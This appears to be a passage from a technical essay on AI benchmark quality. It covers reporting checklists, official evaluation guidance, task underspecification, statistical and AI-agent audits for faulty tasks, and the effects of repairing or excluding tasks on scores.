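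The 13 reporting items apply when authors can't remove every flaw. They cover openness, protection against contamination, the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, known faults and their likely effect on scores, statistical uncertainty, and comparisons with people and trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues use BIRD to show what a good report would contain. A check of 500 randomly chosen BIRD tasks suggested that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong.

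Their method of adjusting scores for such errors is less convincing. If e is the share of wrong references and s is an agent's measured score, they estimate its true success rate as e + (1 − 2e)s. With BIRD's error rate of 11.65%, a score of 60% becomes 57.7%. The formula counts every answer that disagrees with a wrong reference as correct, so an agent that does nothing scores 0% on BIRD, yet the formula gives it an estimated true success rate of 11.65%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with both error rates set to 11.65%, would instead raise the 60% score to 63%. Reporting the error rate is useful, but correcting a score requires knowing which responses the errors affected.

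A benchmark can satisfy the checklist and still have many faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified received full marks for task validity, partly because its tasks came from real issues that developers had fixed. OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 82 of its 500 tasks. The checklist's items for code cover the quality and coverage of tests, but they don't specifically cover whether the tests require more than the instruction does, so authors also need to compare each task's requirements with its checks.

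### What official guidance covers

Official guidance deals more with choosing and running benchmarks than with writing tasks. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

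The International Network's guide builds on that draft. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first best-practice document. The guide's practices include refining instructions to reduce ambiguity and recording each change, the reason for it and its effect. When grading is automated, testers should compare the scores with human judgments on a representative sample. But the guide explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and refers readers who test agents to other work, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist.

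Another draft is closer to test design. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments until 6 October on a framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments around their own objectives. That matches the principle of starting from a claim, but the method covers the assessment as a whole, so task authors still have to decide how to word each task.

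NIST announced the newest draft on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft covers studies of how much AI improves what people can do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. Comments are open until 22 February.

### How much detail is too much

A complete specification can make a task less realistic. For example, a program that unpacks archives should never let a file in the archive overwrite files elsewhere on the user's computer, and an experienced developer would prevent this without being asked. If the instruction mentions the danger, the task no longer tests whether the model would have thought of it. If the instruction doesn't mention it but the hidden tests check for it, an auditor may call the tests too strict.

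*Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, by Wu, describes a similar dispute over a scientific benchmark task. The agent had to model how a leaf takes in carbon dioxide and loses water. A reviewer asked whether agents were failing for the right reason, so Wu had an AI agent test the task with variations on the reference solution. Some of these variations used other constants or equations that plant scientists could defend, and several of those failed the check badly.

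The AI agent first concluded that the task tested whether a model could guess the author's choices. Wu objected to adding the constants and equations to the instruction, because leading models are already very good at turning equations into code. Finding the right constants and equations was the scientific part of the task. On a second reading, the AI agent recognised that the reference solution followed an established family of leaf models, which the instruction had not named.

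Wu's solution was to name the family, leave out the constants and equations, and let models search the internet for them. The instruction would also specify how to interpret the light measurements, and Wu would correct a false statement about the data. Wu's rule is to give only enough context to make the target unique. The task may be hard, but an expert who reasons correctly must be able to pass it.

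This is a good rule, but naming a family of models doesn't guarantee a unique target, because published versions within the family may use different constants. The task author could run several of these versions through the check. If it rejects a defensible one, the task author needs to name a particular version or widen the tolerance. Wu also assumes that AI models would easily solve the task if they had the constants, but doesn't report testing this. Running the task with and without the constants would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding them.

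The sales task shows what an instruction must state and what it can leave the agent to find. The instruction has to give the file name because the name is arbitrary. Whether an order belongs to the month of purchase or payment depends on the shop's rules, which the agent can't work out from bookkeeping skill alone. Instead of explaining those rules, the task writer could put the shop's accounting policy in the folder and write "Follow our accounting policy." The agent then has to find and apply the right rule, as a new employee would, and the task still has only one correct answer.

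A task can leave out a convention only if there is evidence that people in the profession would apply it without being told. The author might give the short version of the task to ten bookkeepers and see whether they all exclude VAT. Even if all ten do, the true share among bookkeepers could be as low as 74%, at a 95% confidence level. If only six do, including VAT is also reasonable, and failing a model for it would test whether the model can guess which convention the author meant.

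### Scoring execution and interpretation separately

One way to handle the dispute is to score execution and interpretation separately. Execution is how well the model does the work when given an exact description of what the task author wants, and interpretation is how well it infers what the author wants from an ordinary request.

For small tasks, a single run can provide both. With the cancelled order changed to €90, each of the eight readings of the original sales request gives a different total. An agent that saves 720.00 has evidently counted payments received in March, left out the cancelled order and included VAT. Its arithmetic is right, but it hasn't used the shop's conventions. A total that matches none of the eight readings probably comes from a calculation error. This method soon becomes impractical, because each extra two-way choice doubles the number of readings, and ten choices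 produce 1,024.

Larger tasks need two versions, one with a full specification and one with a short, realistic request, both graded with the same checks. If a model passes 80% of the full versions and 56% of the short ones, leaving out the detail lowered its score by 24 percentage points. This difference may overstate the model's trouble interpreting requests if the full specification contains hints. As with GDPval's shortened prompts, people in the profession should also attempt the short versions to show how much of the loss was avoidable.

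The short version also needs a fair way to grade agents that ask a question or state an assumption, since either may be the best response when the request and the files leave a point unclear. An agent that reports €780 and adds that this includes VAT serves the shop better than one that reports €780 without comment, but a grader that looks only for €650 fails both. The interpretation score should therefore record whether the agent noticed the ambiguity as well as which reading it chose.

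Writing and checking two versions takes more work, but it shows a difference that users care about and that would be lost in a single score. In AM-Bench, for example, the models' ranking changed with the instructions. Averaging the two scores would hide that difference again. A model that passes 90% of full versions and 40% of short ones has the same 65% average as a model that passes 70% and 60%, but the first is better for someone who writes detailed instructions and the second for someone who doesn't.

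## Finding and repairing faulty tasks at scale

Careful wording and trial runs can keep faults out of a new benchmark, but benchmarks already in use may have thousands of tasks that nobody tested this way. At an hour per question, checking all of MMLU would take one expert about eight years. Experts can decide which tasks to check first by looking for odd patterns in models' results or by having AI agents read the tasks.

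### Questions that weak models pass and strong models fail

If a benchmark measures a single ability, a better model should be more likely to answer any given question correctly. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show that this follows from the usual practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the results reveal about ability, a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty z with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−z)), which rises with θ for every question. Results on any two questions should then correlate positively across models, so a question that correlates negatively with the others may be faulty.

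In this invented example, 1 is a pass and 0 a failure, and question 5 has a wrong answer key.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Truong and colleagues use three signals:

- Item-total correlation compares the results on one question with the models' total scores. It is −0.30 for question 5 and between 0.53 and 0.85 for the others.
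- Tetrachoric correlation compares two questions, treating each pass or failure as a cut-off on a continuous scale. It has the same sign as ad − bc, where a models pass both questions, d fail both, and b and c pass only one or the other. For questions 2 and 5 this is 1 × 0 − 3 × 2, or −6. The signal is a question's average correlation with all the others.
- Item scalability adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

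With only six models, a negative value could easily be due to chance. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

Researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark with the best result, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. That rate applies only to the top-ranked questions and is a poor guide to how many faults the whole benchmark contains. An earlier audit of GSM8K had found 88 invalid questions among 997, so 50 questions picked at random would include about four of them. Guided by the ranking, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that the audit had missed.

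One GSM8K question gives prices in the form "$0.25", but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Another question asks how much four girls raised for a carnival. The answer key lists $2,280, but the amounts add up to $2,180.

The statistics can't identify a faulty question that every model fails, because there is no variation in the results to correlate, so they are of little use for the hardest questions in a new benchmark. They also miss a wrong answer key if the strongest models make the same mistake as its author. A sound question can look suspicious because it tests a different skill from the rest.

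Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions. People judged about 30 of them faulty, nearly all because of the grader. They report a precision of 98% for o1, but with only about 30 faulty questions, that figure is impossible however many questions o1 flagged. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right.

### How an AI auditor reads a task

An AI auditor can examine a task that no model has attempted. Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, works in four steps:

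1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and records where to find each task's instruction, reference answer, environment and grader.
2. An auditor agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, opens those files and compares them. In static mode it sees only the task itself, while in trajectory mode it also reads records of earlier attempts.
3. The auditor judges whether five experienced people in the field, given only the instruction, could reliably produce work that passes. It rates the task 0 if they could, 1 (a minor fault) if they would have to work out which reading the grader wants, and 2 (a major fault) if no amount of expertise would be enough. A task that is clear but very hard gets 0.
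4. For each fault, the auditor cites the files that show it, explains how it affects the results and suggests a fix.

One faulty question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of place it was painted for. The answer key gives "royal palace", but he painted it for the convent of San Marco in Florence, so a model that recognises the painting will probably choose "religious institution" and be marked wrong.

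In static mode, the auditor found major faults in 8,819 (25.7%) of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Another 15.1% had only minor faults. The share with major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. An audit costs about $0.60 per task.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which makes a similar comparison with a single prompt. In one task, BenchGuard found that the instruction calls for molecules in SMILES, a chemical notation, while the grader checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet", although each file looks reasonable on its own.

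Both teams compared the auditors' findings with lists of known faults to measure recall (the share of known faults the auditors found) and precision (the share of their findings that match a known fault). A finding is a strict match if it identifies the same cause as a known fault, and a partial match if it points to the right part of the task but describes a different problem. All results in the table are for Claude Opus 4.6.

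| Benchmark | Known faults | Auditor | Recall: strict / with partial | Precision: strict / with partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 21 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 66.7% / 81.0% | 58.3% / 70.8% |
| BIXBench (bioinformatics) | 24 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 62.5% / 79.2% | 50.0% / 71.4% |
| BIXBench | 24 | BenchGuard | 54.2% / 79.2% | 38.7% / 67.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 12 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 83.3% / 91.7% | 40.7% / 51.9% |
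| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | BenchGuard | 83.3% / 91.7% | not given / 58.1% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a real fault counts as a false alarm if it isn't on the list of known faults. In one BIXBench task, the reference program drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models that Tu and colleagues tried flagged this, but the experts who revised the benchmark had not listed it. The recall on ScienceAgentBench may be too high, because BenchGuard's own audit found the 12 known faults, although the benchmark's authors confirmed them.

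Using several models finds more faults but creates more work. On BIXBench, the best single model found 13 of the 24 known faults, and five models together found 20 for less than $15. But the five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, for people to sort through.

### Why 25.7% is an estimate

Nobody has checked most of the 8,819 flagged tasks. Human reviewers checked 56 major findings and agreed fully with 73% of them, or 91% counting partial agreement. One finding they rejected concerned a task that asks for sources on AI models, preferably official websites. The auditor had objected that the only source the grader accepted for one model was a private individual's copy of the code.

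The auditor also misses faults. If 73% of its flags are right and it finds between 62.5% and 83.3% of all faults (the strict recall in the table), the true rate of faulty tasks would be between 23% and 30%. This range is uncertain because the 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them about medicine or safety, and those two fields account for more than a third of the flagged tasks. Wang and colleagues also audited only a sample of the larger benchmarks, in one case 200 of more than a million tasks.

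Static mode clearly finds too few major faults in some benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in at least 82. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited in both modes, static mode rated as major only about half of the major faults found in trajectory mode.

Running a task gives stronger evidence than reading its files. *Veritas* (2026) describes an auditor that writes correct and incorrect responses and submits them to the grader, while a second agent tries to refute each finding. In 27 of 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the grader accepted an incorrect response or rejected a correct one. People still have to check the auditor's judgment of which responses are correct.

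### Repair or exclusion

Once experts confirm a fault, they can repair the task or exclude it. Exclusion is quick, and anyone with per-task results can recalculate old scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues found that the leading agent's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when tasks with major faults were excluded, and to 90.8% when all flagged tasks were excluded. Excluding all flagged tasks also moved one agent up eight places in the ranking and another down eight.

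Excluding flagged tasks also makes it easy for a developer to inflate its own model's score by dropping only the ones the model fails. This is harder if the developer sets the exclusion rule before looking at the scores and publishes the list of excluded tasks.

Repairing faulty tasks keeps them in the test. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were repaired for version 2.1. AI agents gathered evidence and proposed changes, a program reran the reference solutions, and the maintainers decided which changes to accept. One task was to speed up a database query, but a hidden check also required the database file to stay unchanged, so the maintainers added this requirement to the instruction. Twelve of the 28 tasks had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, as happened with OSWorld's live websites.

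When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places. The overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Most agents scored higher after the repairs, but the two weakest scored lower. Some repairs had made tasks stricter.

Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were rated hard, so excluding them would have left an easier benchmark. According to Buchanan and colleagues' fitted line, an agent scoring 75% on version 2.0 would score about 80% on version 2.1. Several agents scoring about 75% rose to 87% or 88% when Wang and colleagues excluded every task they had flagged. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different agents and flagged different tasks.

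Repairs can introduce new faults, so they need testing. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one engineer corrected the instruction, and a second wrote a program from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The repair went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. One task was to list the names of installed applications, and models reported "Sample.app" when the correct answer in the test was "Sample". After an engineer added an instruction to remove ".app", all five systems compared solved the task, which none had solved before.

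The second engineer's program shows that the new instruction is sufficient, but not whether the tests would catch a wrong program. The team had a rule against changing tests to fit an instruction and wrote almost no new tests, so it discarded 33 tasks whose tests were too weak and repaired only one such task. In all, it discarded 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391. The best system now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

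New scores can't be compared with older ones once faulty tasks have been repaired or excluded. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 faulty ones. A model passes 64 of the sound tasks and two of the faulty ones, and would pass 14 of the 20 after repair. Its score is 66% on the original benchmark, 80% if the faulty tasks are excluded, and 78% if they are repaired.

| Version | Tasks | Passes | Score |
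|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| Faulty tasks excluded | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Faulty tasks repaired | 100 | 78 | 78% |

The model is the same in every row. If a competing model scores 78% on the repaired version, comparing that with the old 66% would suggest 12 points of progress that never happened. Testers therefore need to run the older model on the repaired version as well. If only the grader has changed, they can regrade the older model's saved responses instead, as *CodeAssay* (2026) did with programs for 135 tasks.

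### Why passes need checking too

Most methods for finding faulty tasks start from failed attempts. For example, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 attempts, all of which the benchmarks had scored as failures, so, like the physics audit, it could not detect wrongly accepted work.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined only programs that had passed a benchmark's tests, 4,487 in all. For each program, an AI agent looked for requirements in the instruction that the program might violate and wrote new tests for them. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed. If the program failed the test, a second agent checked whether the instruction called for the behaviour being tested.

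By this standard, 34.4% of the passing programs broke a requirement, and counting them as failures would lower the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Most of the programs came from one benchmark, DeepSWE, where 43.5% of passing programs broke a requirement. The rate was 19% across the other four benchmarks and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures depend on the second agent's reading of the instructions, so people should check a sample before anyone treats them as error rates.

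The cheaper version of TestJack audits a few randomly chosen passing programs for each task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. It found 72.4% of the violations for 15.4% of the full audit's cost. But about half of the programs it rejected had passed the full audit, mainly because vague instructions made it unclear what the programs had to do.

Testers can correct a score in either direction by reviewing a random sample of both passes and failures. Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 attempts, and experts who review 100 passes and 100 failures find that 10 of the passes are wrong and 20 of the failures are right. That implies that about 60 of the 600 passes are wrong and about 80 of the 400 failures are right, so the corrected score is (600 − 60 + 80)/1,000, or 62%. Reviewing only the failures would have given 68%, and reviewing only the passes 54%.

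People also need to check a sample of the tasks that an AI auditor doesn't flag, for the same reason. Reviewers checked by hand all 34 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues' auditor had examined from another benchmark. They confirmed 12 of the auditor's 14 flags but also found faults it had missed, including two plausible answers to a question from Humanity's Last Exam.

### What a report should state

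The table shows what a report could say about the model in the earlier example, with invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, with a public list of changes since 1.0 |
| Exclusions | None; 20 tasks repaired, listed by name |
| Grader | Hidden tests, version 1.1, run on a clean machine |
| Attempts and limits | One attempt per task, 30 minutes each |
| Estimated fault rate | 3 of 50 randomly chosen tasks still faulty (6%, 95% confidence interval 1–17%) |
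| Results on both sets | 66% on version 1.0, 78% on version 1.1 |

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also recommends releasing every individual grade so that others can recalculate the scores when new faults are found. Time limits belong in the report because they can affect scores as much as faulty tasks do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another at the standard time limit, but most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues gave the model 32 times as long.

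The report also has to define what counts as a fault. Five counts of the same 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro give very different fault rates. Aggarwal and Hu cite the count based on public reports.

| What was counted | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major faults in Wang and colleagues' static audit | 85 | 12% |
| Problems that users and outside auditors had reported publicly | 119 | 16% |
| Broken tasks, according to OpenAI's AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% |
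| Broken tasks, according to OpenAI's engineers | 249 | 34% |
| Tasks repaired or discarded for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 480 | 66% |

The 66% includes 223 tasks in which the team changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running tests unrelated to the task. Without those 223 tasks, the share is 35%, close to the engineers' figure.
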